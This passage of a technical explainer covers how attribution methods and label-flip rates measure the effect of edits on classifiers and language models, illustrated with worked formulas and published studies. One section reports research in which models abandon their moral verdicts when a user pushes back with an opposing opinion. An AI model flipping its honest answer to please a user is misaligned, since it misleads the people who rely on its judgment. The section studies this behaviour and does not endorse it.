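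$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a subset without $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is the score when the model is given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's expected score given those features, so the baseline score is the model's average score over the data.

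Both methods obey the same accounting rule. If $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $s$ the input's score and $s_0$ the baseline's score, then

$$\sum_i a_i = s - s_0$$

Subtracting the threshold $t$ from both scores gives the margin:

$$m = (s_0 - t) + \sum_i a_i$$

The margin is therefore the baseline's own margin plus all the attributions. If removing feature $i$ lowers the score by exactly $a_i$, the shift is $-a_i$, and a positive label flips when $a_i$ is larger than $m$. (The attributions have to explain the log-odds if the margin is in log-odds.)

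The rule constrains only the sum of the attributions, so an explanation could credit the wrong feature with the whole difference and still satisfy it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods built to satisfy the rule trivially pass a check of the sum. Testing a single attribution requires changing that feature and measuring how much the classifier's output shifts.

### Three words and three intercepts

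Suppose a linear classifier labels a film review as positive when its log-odds are at least 0. The word "superb" adds 1.5 to the log-odds, "warm" adds 0.4 and "funny" adds 0.3. The baseline is a review with none of these words, and its score is the intercept. With this baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give attributions of 1.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

The table gives the score of a review that contains all three words, before and after removing one of them, for three possible intercepts.

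| Intercept | All three words | Without "superb" | Without "warm" | Without "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.2 | −1.3 (flips) | −0.2 (flips) | −0.1 (flips) |
| −1.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 (flips) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| +0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

With an intercept of −2.0, removing any one word flips the label, so a flip test would not distinguish "funny" from "superb". With −1.0, only removing "superb" flips it, and with +0.5, no single removal does. The words' contributions are the same in every row. Raising the intercept has the same effect on labels as lowering the threshold by the same amount, so a company can change which words appear to matter just by adjusting its threshold.

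We can predict every entry in the table by comparing each attribution with the margin. All three attributions exceed a margin of 0.2, only 1.5 exceeds 1.2, and none exceeds 2.7. The flips alone don't determine the attributions, so we couldn't tell from them that "superb" contributes five times as much as "funny".

### Contributing and being pivotal

A feature is pivotal if changing it alone would change the outcome. A feature can contribute to the outcome without being pivotal. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is pivotal. If the candidate wins 11–0, no supporter is pivotal, although each still contributes one vote.

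Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that gives partial credit to voters who are not pivotal. The degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the voter pivotal. In the 6–5 election $k$ is 0, so each supporter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 election five other people would have to switch sides first, so the degree is 1/6. A voter who could not become pivotal under any such changes has a degree of 0.

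This is more informative than a flip, but it counts changes without considering their size. With an intercept of −0.2, the review classifier gives the review a score of 2.0, and the label now flips only when all three words are removed. Each word becomes pivotal after the other two are removed, so all three have a degree of responsibility of 1/3, even though they contribute unequally. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a more extreme case, in which a voter with one vote has a degree of 1/2 next to a voter with 1,000, provided that voters may split their votes.

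### Influence on the label

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measured a feature's influence on the label itself. For one person's decision, they replaced the feature with a random value drawn from the data, kept the other features, and took the probability that the label changed as the feature's influence. They tested this on a classifier that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated, every feature had an influence of zero.

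The classifier must have used some of those features, since it had no other inputs. Datta and colleagues explain the zeros with the example of a rule that approves only people who are both old and on a high income. A young person on a low income is still rejected if only age or only income changes, but is approved if both change. Datta and colleagues therefore also change sets of features together, and use the Shapley formula to average what each feature adds to the sets.

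Averaging over sets finds influence that single changes miss, but the results still depend on the margin. For the same three-word review, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the classifier labels the review positive with only the words in $S$, and 0 otherwise.

| Intercept | "superb" | "warm" | "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an intercept of −2.0, the positive label needs all three words, so they share the credit equally. With an intercept of −1.0, "superb" is enough alone and the other words are never enough without it, so "superb" gets all the credit. The threshold turns each score into a 0 or a 1 before the averaging, so the attributions can't recover how far each score was from the threshold.

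Datta and colleagues compare label influence to power in US presidential elections, where Pennsylvania and Ohio tend to have more power over the result than California and Texas, which have more electors. Label influence suits a rejected applicant who wants to know whether income decided the case, but an auditor who wants to know how heavily the model weighs income needs attributions of the score. Label-based measures need less access to the model. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, by Datta, Datta and colleagues, describes an earlier one that uses only a set of points already labelled by an unknown classifier.

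### When the attribution and the measured shift disagree

In the linear example, removing a word lowers the score by exactly its attribution. Most modern classifiers are not linear, and interactions between features are one reason the attribution can differ from the drop in score. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example in which the score is the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to the feature with value 1, and Shapley values assign 0.5 to each. Yet setting either feature alone to 0 lowers the score by 1. These two drops add up to 2, but the accounting rule requires the attributions to add up to 1, so no method that obeys the rule could match both drops.

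Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Their formal argument for integrated gradients doesn't settle it either, since Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. (They then prove uniqueness under other sets of assumptions.)

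Redundant features produce the opposite mismatch. If the score is the larger of two features that both equal 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing one leaves the score at 1 because the other feature still equals 1. Language models have internal backups of this kind. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a study in which later components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's effect, so the measured shift was only about 30% of its contribution.

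A score saturates when it stops responding to a feature. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature does, then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the slope is zero, so a method that uses only the local slope gives the feature an attribution of zero, even though setting it to 0 would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients correctly gives an attribution of 1 because its path includes the sloped part. But this is a poor guide to smaller edits, since lowering the feature from 2 to 1.5 has no effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a similar problem with attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each earlier word. A small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its underlying score has changed by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, or 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

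Even in a linear model, the choice of baseline can make a feature's attribution differ from the effect of deleting it. SHAP compares a feature with its average in the data. If "superb" has a weight of 1.5 and appears in 20% of reviews, its attribution in a review that contains it is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, but deleting the word lowers the score by 1.5. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares black and white baselines on pictures of dogs. More of the dog's pixels received attributions when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between pixel and baseline.

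One way to avoid this is to use the edited input as the baseline. The attributions then add up to the measured shift with its sign reversed, which is useful for dividing a shift among several edited features. But if the edit changed only one feature, that feature's attribution equals the size of the shift by construction, so the match is not evidence that the method works.

Edits also tend to change more than the feature under study. Replacing "superb" with "decent" removes one contribution and adds another, and deleting a word may leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines attributions as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of edits within a chosen tolerance. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that, when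 several methods are compared, removal tests may destroy more information for some than for others, and so penalise those methods unfairly.

When a language model reasons in text before giving a verdict, an edit to the prompt can change the reasoning as well. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that what an attribution means in such models depends on what the method holds fixed. If the method holds the reasoning fixed, the attribution leaves out any effect the edit has through the reasoning, whereas a full rerun on the edited prompt includes that effect.

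The size and direction of a mismatch help to find its cause. Suppose a word has an attribution of 0.4, so deleting it should shift the score by −0.4. A measured shift of −0.1 points to redundancy or saturation, and one of −1.5 points to an interaction or to a side effect of the edit. A few more runs can usually separate these:

- Remove the word and a suspected partner, separately and then together. If the joint shift differs from the sum of the separate shifts, the two interact.
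- Change the feature in smaller steps, if it has a range of values, to find out where the score stops responding.
- Make the same change in several wordings. If the shift varies a lot, side effects of the wording are probably involved.
- Recompute the attribution with another baseline. If it moves toward the measured shift, the original baseline was part of the problem.

### Attributions measured from the boundary

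Wang, Fredrikson and Datta proposed boundary-based integrated gradients, which applies the usual formula but takes its baseline from the decision boundary, at the nearest input with a different label. If the score is the gap between two classes' logits, it is zero at the boundary, so the attributions add up to the margin.

This sounds ideal for comparing attributions with margins, but it makes the size of each attribution depend on the margin. In a linear model, the shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight $w_i$, which gives

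$$a_i = m\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

In the review example, "superb" receives 90% of the margin, "warm" 6.4% and "funny" 3.6%. The attribution of "superb" is therefore 0.18 when the margin is 0.2 and 2.43 when the margin is 2.7, although the word adds 1.5 to the score in both cases. Boundary attributions show which features keep an input on its side of the boundary, but their sizes can't be used to compare a feature's strength across inputs.

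Finding the nearest boundary point exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Wang and colleagues ran several attacks that search for small label-changing perturbations and kept the closest result. On 1,500 photographs, 54% of the attribution fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object, against 50% for ordinary integrated gradients. For a network trained to resist such attacks, the figures were 74% and 65%. Neither comparison tested whether the attributions predict the effect of an edit. *MFABA* (2023), a later boundary-based method, criticises the straight path from the boundary to the input and replaces it.

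### Logit difference or accuracy when activations are replaced

Researchers also edit a model's internals. In activation patching, they run a language model on one input and save the output of one internal component. They then run the model on a second input and replace that component's output with the saved one. To measure the effect, they can count how often the answer flips or calculate how much the logit difference between two candidate answers shifts.

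Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for finding which components matter. Many components usually contribute to an answer, so counting flips can make a substantial contributor look irrelevant because its effect alone doesn't cross the threshold, or make one of many look decisive because it happens to tip the total. Probabilities have a milder form of the same problem, since a given logit shift changes them less when they are near 0 or 1. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) confirms that the choice between probability and logit difference can change which part of a prompt stands out.

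An experiment by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows how far the measures can diverge. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences that stop just before a name the model should supply. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The logit difference between the right and wrong names averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Patching a single direction in one layer reduced this difference by 46.7% on average, but the model switched to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters even if it rarely changes the prediction, because three such components together would reliably do so.

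The same experiment also shows that a large shift can be misleading. Patching the entire layer, rather than the one direction, slightly increased the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues concluded that patching the one direction had switched on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for this task. The 46.7% shift was real, but it was not evidence that the model ordinarily relies on that direction.

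The logit difference can also mislead in simpler ways. A patch that damages the model in general may lower the logit of whichever answer the model favoured, and the resulting shift can look like a specific effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's log-probability separately. They consider accuracy a good metric for the final test of whether a proposed set of components is enough to perform the task, since getting the answer right is what matters there.

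### How well attributions predict measured shifts

Patching thousands of components one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching. This method multiplies the change in each component's activation by the local slope of the output with respect to that activation. Researchers can test these estimates, called attributions, against the shifts they measure with activation patching.

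Agreement between the two methods varies widely across models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them layer by layer in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another.

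Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer an explanation and a warning sign. Let $M(a)$ be the output as a function of a component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes. The true effect is $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, and attribution patching estimates it as $\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$. The largest part of the error is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

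where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes along the way. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 0 means that the estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

They found that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network rather than the patched component. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Using the whole network's curvature in five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) had already ruled out layer normalization, a rescaling step inside the network, as a cause of the inaccuracy in GPT-2 Small, because removing it did not make attribution patching more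 accurate.

The errors may be concentrated enough to correct with little computation. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. It proposes measuring a few effects exactly and using them to adjust the estimates.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found that integrated gradients and SHAP poorly predicted the effects of altering features. They trained small classifiers to recognise positive film reviews from features inside GPT-2 Small, and attributed the classifiers' scores to those features. They then altered each feature and measured the shift in GPT-2's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". The rank correlation between the size of the attribution and the size of the shift was only 0.26 to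 0.28, and the attributions did not significantly predict the shift's direction. This may be partly because the attributions explain the small classifiers, while the shifts were measured in GPT-2's own output.

In the nonlinear classifier, the attribution methods correlated much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between two methods on a ranking is therefore not independent confirmation that the ranking is right.

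Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which change had caused the shift in sentiment. Attributions scored 0.79 at identifying the affected features when the edit inserted a sentiment clause, but only 0.52 when it deleted a sentiment word, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a deletion, it seems safer to compute attributions on the original text, where the word is still present.

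Measuring the shift for a single edited input takes only one more run of the model, so there is little reason to estimate it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) extends this direct approach to long prompts by defining each passage's attribution as the change in the output when that passage is left out. Its algorithm estimates those changes accurately on Llama-3.2-1B, with a guarantee that depends on the model being stable in a specific mathematical sense.

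## Why the same effect gives different flip rates

An edit that shifts every score by the same amount can flip a fifth of the labels in one dataset and very few in another. The flip rate depends on how far the scores move and how many inputs start near the threshold. For small shifts, a short formula separates these two factors.

### The density of margins at the threshold

Suppose an edit lowers every score by 0.1 log-odds. It flips only the inputs whose margins were between 0 and 0.1. If $f(m)$ is the density of the signed margins, meaning the share of inputs per unit of margin around $m$, then the edit flips about $0.1 \times f(0)$ of all inputs. An edit that raises every score by 0.3 flips the inputs whose margins were between −0.3 and 0, which is about $0.3 \times f(0)$ of all inputs.

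Most edits shift different inputs by different amounts, so sort the inputs into groups with the same shift $d$. If the shifts do not depend on the margins, every group has the same density of margins at the threshold, and about $f(0)\,|d|$ of each group flips. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{flip rate} \approx f(0)\,\mathbb{E}|d|$$

where $\mathbb{E}|d|$ is the mean absolute shift. Counting each flip to the positive label as +1 and each flip to the negative label as −1 gives the net change in the share of positive labels:

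$$\text{net change} \approx f(0)\,\mathbb{E}[d]$$

The formula is for small shifts because its derivation assumes that the density stays roughly constant over the distances the scores move. The derivation also assumes that shifts do not depend on margins. If they do, the formula still holds, but with the mean absolute shift of inputs near the threshold instead of the overall mean. The flip rate then gives no information about how the edit affects confident predictions, which may be most of the dataset.

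### A shift of 0.5 with three sets of margins

Suppose an edit raises every score by 0.5 log-odds, and the margins follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold. The edit flips 19.1% of the labels if the standard deviation of the margins is 1, but only 4.0% if it is 5. In both cases, it multiplies every input's odds by 1.65.

| Mean margin | Standard deviation | Density at the threshold | Flip rate from the formula | Exact flip rate |
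|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.399 | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| 0 | 5 | 0.080 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| −2 | 1 | 0.054 | 2.7% | 4.4% |

The last row has the same standard deviation as the first but a higher threshold, as when an employer interviews only the top 2% of applicants. Dividing the shifts by the standard deviation would therefore not remove the difference between 19.1% and 4.4%. The formula is also least accurate here, because the density more than doubles within half a unit below the threshold. Lowering every score by 0.5 instead of raising it would flip only 1.7%.

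Effects of different sizes can also give the same flip rate. With a standard deviation of 5, a shift of 2.5 flips 19.1% of the labels, the same rate as in the first row, even though the effect is five times as large.

Changing the gender in an input may shift a model's scores consistently but flip hardly any labels if most inputs are far from the threshold. Flip rates from different models, datasets or thresholds therefore can't be compared as effect sizes unless the density of margins at the threshold is the same. Checking that requires the scores, and with the scores you can compute the shifts directly.

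*When Names Change Verdicts* audited 11 language models and found that authority cues flipped 22.6% of finance decisions and 0% of customer-service decisions (95% confidence interval up to 3.4%). The cues may carry more weight in finance, or the finance cases may just have been closer calls.

### Gross and net flips

The flip rate counts flips in both directions, while the net change is flips in one direction minus flips in the other. If half the scores rise by 0.5 and half fall by 0.5, the flip rate in the first row of the table is still 19.1%, but the net change is zero.

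Dividing the net change by the flip rate cancels the density:

$$\frac{\text{net change}}{\text{flip rate}} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{\mathbb{E}|d|}$$

The ratio of the mean signed shift to the mean absolute shift is one of the few things about the shifts that can be estimated from labels alone. If 80 of 100 flips go from positive to negative and 20 go the other way, the ratio is about −0.6, so the edit pushes scores downward fairly consistently. The ratio doesn't measure the size of the shift. It also depends on the formula's assumptions and requires a dataset that covers both sides of the threshold.

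Some of the best evidence on gross and net flips comes from research on compressed language models. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models with quantized copies, which store their numbers less precisely. They counted a flip when an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Quantization changes the model rather than the input, but the same arithmetic applies.

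They found flip rates of up to 13.6% with little change in accuracy. The highest rate came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy there fell by 2.36 percentage points, so about 8.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 5.6% from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another raises the flip rate to 20.9%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a 4-bit copy of the same model had exactly the accuracy of the original, but 6.09% of answers flipped.

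Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance surprisingly well, given that a wrong answer on a four-option question can become right in only one way, while a right answer can become wrong in three. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the top margin, the gap in probability between the two most probable options. They found that answers changed mostly where this margin was small. It averaged 0.715 for the Llama model's right answers on MMLU and 0.493 for its wrong ones. In the compressed copy with the most flips, 24.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 16.9% of the right ones. Their figures also imply that about 44% of the wrong answers that changed became right, well above the third expected by chance, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

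Gross and net figures can differ widely. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that if two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, the share that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Between 0% and 80% of answers can therefore flip between right and wrong while the net change in accuracy is zero.

The same perturbation can also give different flip rates on different tests. For the 4-bit copy, 6.09% of answers flipped on PIQA and 10.26% on WinoGrande, which also has two options per question. The original model was right on 77% of PIQA questions and 66% of WinoGrande questions, and Dutta and colleagues observe that easier tests generally have fewer flips. Margins may not explain the whole difference, because compression may disturb the scores more on one test than another.

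*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) finds the same pattern in a study of option bias in multiple-choice tests. Flip rates fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Accuracy caps the flip rate in that study (with four options and 90% accuracy, at most 40% of questions can flip), and this cap alone can produce part of such a correlation. But the −0.88 comes from cases where the cap allowed any flip rate, and the correlation was −0.94 when accuracy and flips were measured on different questions. Ranking models by flip rate therefore partly ranks them by accuracy.

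### A test of the formula on 802 perturbed models

Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested a version of the density formula on a much larger scale. The study covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open language models. Original and copy read the same text, and a flip occurs wherever they disagree about the most likely next word or word fragment (token). The formula is

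$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|}{2}$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two highest log-probabilities, $\Delta g$ is its shift, and $\rho(0)$ is the density of gaps at zero.

The factor of one half is needed because the gap measures the margin without a sign. With thousands of possible tokens, there is no positive or negative side, so the gap is always zero or more. A shift flips the choice only if it narrows the gap, and compression narrows gaps about as often as it widens them (across 372 of the copies, the median share of narrowing shifts was 50.4%). With two classes, the two formulas agree, because ignoring the sign of the margin counts inputs just below the threshold together with those just above it. This doubles the density at zero, and the factor of one half cancels the doubling.

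The prediction was accurate on average. The median ratio of measured to predicted flip rate ranged from 0.93 to 1.09, depending on the collection of text.

The flip rate was also close to the mean total variation distance between the two models' predictions, with a median ratio of 1.05 over all 802 copies and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. The ratio should be near one if only two tokens compete and gaps are spread evenly near zero. A small shift $\Delta g$ then changes the leading token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,|\Delta g|$, which is also the total variation distance. Integrating $p(1-p)$ over all gaps from zero upward gives one half, so the mean distance is $\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|/2$, the same as the flip rate.

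Real predictions depart from this simple case in two ways that happen to offset each other, though the cancellation is not guaranteed. Larger gaps are rarer, which raises the ratio, while tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Almeida Felicio proves an upper limit on flips for a given total variation distance. The median copy reached only 16% of that limit, so a perturbation concentrated on near-ties could flip many more choices for the same distance. On computer code, the median ratio for one model outside the original 19 dropped to 0.91.

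KL divergence, which many compression reports use, converts into flips much less reliably. For small shifts, KL grows with the square of the shift, so flips grow with about the square root of KL, but the multiplier varied fourfold across models and texts. A KL of 0.01 corresponds to about 2.2% flips on school mathematics problems and 4.6% on encyclopedia text. In the mathematics problems, the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. When Almeida Felicio compared pairs of copies across models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 11% of pairs and the lower total variation in about 1%.

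Almeida Felicio, like Dutta and colleagues, perturbed the model rather than the input, so the ratio of 1.05 needs checking before it is applied to edited inputs. Compression acts roughly like random noise on the logits, but an edit usually shifts them in a particular direction, which sometimes depends on the model's own answer. If a user argues against each answer the model gives, every shift may be toward the threshold. With normally distributed margins and a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.5 toward the threshold flips 38.3% of labels, twice the 19.1% flipped by an edit that raises every score by 0.5.

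### Averaging over thresholds

The density drops out altogether if one averages over thresholds. For scores between 0 and 1, an input flips at exactly those thresholds that lie between its old score $s_i$ and its new score $s'_i$. These thresholds make up a fraction $|s'_i - s_i|$ of the whole range. If someone draws the threshold at random, with every value equally likely, that fraction is the probability that input $i$ flips. Averaging over the inputs gives

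$$\int_0^1 \text{flip rate}(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|s'_i - s_i|$$

The right-hand side is the mean absolute score shift. The identity is exact, so it holds for large shifts and for shifts that depend on margins. By the same argument with signs, the net change in positive labels, averaged over thresholds, equals the mean signed shift.

For example, the four celebrity-name swaps from the first section produced shifts with sizes of 0.21, 0.05, 0.16 and 0.06, with a mean of 0.12.

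| Threshold | Swaps that flip the label | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 or below | none | 0% |
| above 0.69, up to 0.74 | Timberlake to Rihanna, Swift to Rihanna | 50% |
| above 0.74, up to 0.80 | Timberlake to Rihanna, Timberlake to Swift, Perry to Swift | 75% |
| above 0.80, up to 0.90 | Timberlake to Rihanna, Timberlake to Swift | 50% |
| above 0.90 | none | 0% |

Averaging the flip rates, weighted by the width of each row, gives 0.12 again, even though the rate for these swaps at any single threshold is 0%, 50% or 75%. Averaging over thresholds also restores the order of the individual swaps, since Timberlake to Rihanna flips the label at 21% of thresholds and Swift to Rihanna at 5%.

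Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, prove a related result for groups of people. At each threshold, they take the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. The average of this difference over all thresholds equals the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions, divided by the length of the score range. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement of scores that would turn one distribution into the other. It is at least as large as the difference between the groups' mean scores, and can be larger because one group may be ahead at some thresholds and behind at others.

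Comparing groups can miss shifts that comparing edited pairs would show. If an edit moves one applicant's score from 0.3 to 0.7 and another's from 0.7 to 0.3, the distribution of scores stays the same, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, but the mean absolute shift is 0.4.

The average over thresholds also depends on the scale, because thresholds drawn evenly in probability are not even in log-odds. Becker and colleagues warn that a company could hide a disparity by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups differ little and shrinking the parts where they differ most. They instead draw the threshold from the scores that occur in the population, which gives the same result for probabilities and log-odds. For edited pairs, this average is the mean change in an input's percentile rank.

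### When shifts depend on the score

Prabhakaran and colleagues defined separate measures for scores and labels in 2019. They took 1,000 online comments containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she" from each of four sources and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. Their score measure, ScoreSens, is the mean signed change in score for a given name. On Reddit comments, some names raised the average toxicity score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02.

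Their label measure, LabelDist, takes the comments labelled toxic before or after the replacement and gives the share whose label changed, averaged over names. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.40 across thresholds for the same model, comments and names.

LabelDist is not a flip rate in the sense used here, because it leaves out comments that were never labelled toxic. Suppose a classifier labels 20 of 1,000 comments toxic before the edit and 20 after it, with 15 in common. Ten labels have flipped, so the flip rate is 1%, but LabelDist is 10 out of 25, or 0.40. LabelDist is a reasonable measure of how stable the toxic label is, but it tends to look high when few comments receive that label.

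Prabhakaran and colleagues also found that the average size of a comment's shift had a correlation of −0.48 with its original toxicity score, so names moved the scores of mild comments more than those of very toxic ones. This casts doubt on the assumption that shifts do not depend on margins. At a high threshold, names barely move the inputs near the boundary, so multiplying the density by the overall mean shift would predict too many flips. At a threshold in the range of milder comments, it would predict too few. LabelDist still stayed high at high thresholds, probably because so few comments count as toxic there.

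### Starting points differ between models

Two models can start from different margins on the same inputs. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested how language models allocate medical resources between two people, and measured how much additional facts changed the probability of choosing one of them. When the added fact was whether that person was a caregiver, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest mean shift in the study but a flip rate of only 0.19, while GPT-5-mini had a smaller mean shift and a flip rate of 0.81. In some cases DeepSeek's probabilities started further below the 0.5 threshold, so even a large shift did not always cross it. Ranking the two models by flip rate would therefore reverse the order of their effects. The study uses the mean shift as its main measure, partly for this reason and partly because it is more stable with only 20 repetitions.

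In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how a model's starting point affects whether it flips when a user pushes back. They asked eleven models whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short stories was morally wrong or acceptable. Each model judged each story 21 times, and they used the split between the two answers to estimate how close the story was to that model's boundary. They then replayed one of the model's answers, followed by a line in which the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict. They subtracted the flip rate without that line from the flip rate with it.

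Pooled over ten of the models, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger for stories near the model's boundary than for stories on which all 21 answers agreed. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5 it was 91.7 points near the boundary (on only ten stories), 17.5 points on the unanimous stories and 25.5 points overall. Huang and Zhang write the overall figure as a weighted sum,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bar{\Delta}_b$$

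where $\bar\Delta_b$ is the average effect among stories at a given distance from the boundary, $n_b$ is the number of such stories and $N$ is the total. A test with more ambiguous stories would raise the overall figure without any change in the model.

Using the same stories for every model does not equalise the weights, because the sets of stories near the boundary overlapped only weakly between models, with a median correlation of 0.25. Each model in effect had its own mix of easy and borderline cases.

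The unanimous stories still supplied about half of the total effect in the three models that the stated opinion moved most, because there were so many of them (175 to 223 of the 240). A report that kept only the boundary cases would miss much of the pushback's effect.

### Choosing sensitive cases

Researchers sometimes choose borderline cases on purpose, since an edit that flips nothing is not very informative. The choice can raise the flip rate enormously. Take the second row of the earlier table again, with margins that have a standard deviation of 5, but let the edit lower every score by 0.5:

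| Inputs in the test | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 4.0% |
| Margins between −1 and 1 | 25% |
| Margins between 0 and 1 | 50% |
| Margins between 0 and 0.5 | 100% |

The third row keeps only inputs that start with the positive label, which removes every input that the edit pushes away from the threshold. The net change then has the same size as the flip rate, so their ratio no longer measures how consistent the flips are in direction.

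*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) gives both kinds of figure for the same sort of edit. Four language models played professionals deciding whether to launch a system, such as a hospital triage assistant, and could first inspect evidence about its safety. The full benchmark has 900 scenarios, which vary the cost of inspecting, the probability and severity of a problem, and the form of the evidence. The evidence might be a named safety report the model could search for, or general background records it could look through.

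Across the full benchmark, the form of the evidence made little difference. The model's decision whether to inspect the background records stayed the same in 74% to 97% of matched scenarios, depending on the models and forms compared. In a follow-up experiment, Tafveez took 25 cases per model in which the model had skipped the records and rewrote the evidence as a possible report. This flipped 48% to 80% of the decisions.

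Tafveez chose cases for diagnostic sensitivity, from scenarios in which a model had already inspected less often with background records than with a form closer to a report. The follow-up therefore partly measured whether a known difference would recur, and it could observe flips only from skipping to inspecting. Tafveez states that these flip rates are diagnostics rather than average effects. They show that a variable can govern a decision, but not how often it does.

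The selection is useful for that narrower purpose, and comparisons between edits can still be informative if the cases are similar. Removing the cost of inspection flipped 91% to 100% of selected skip decisions, depending on the model. Raising the stated probability of a problem to 70% flipped 9% to 30% in three models and 66% in the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus inspected in about 96% of the main benchmark's runs, so its selected cases came from the few settings in which it had skipped. Its 66% flip rate therefore can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole benchmark.

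If the researcher chose cases by margin alone and recorded how many inputs fell in each range of margins, the weighted sum from Huang and Zhang converts the selected cases' flip rates into an overall rate. With the figures in the table above, inputs with margins between −1 and 1 make up 15.9% of the dataset, and 25% of them flip. The edit flips nothing outside that range, so the overall rate is 25% of 15.9%, which matches the original 4.0%. If the researcher chose cases by how they had responded to an earlier version of the edit, as in the follow-up with the safety reports, no such weights exist, and the researcher needs a fresh sample to estimate the overall rate.

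## Comparing the edit with harmless edits and with noise

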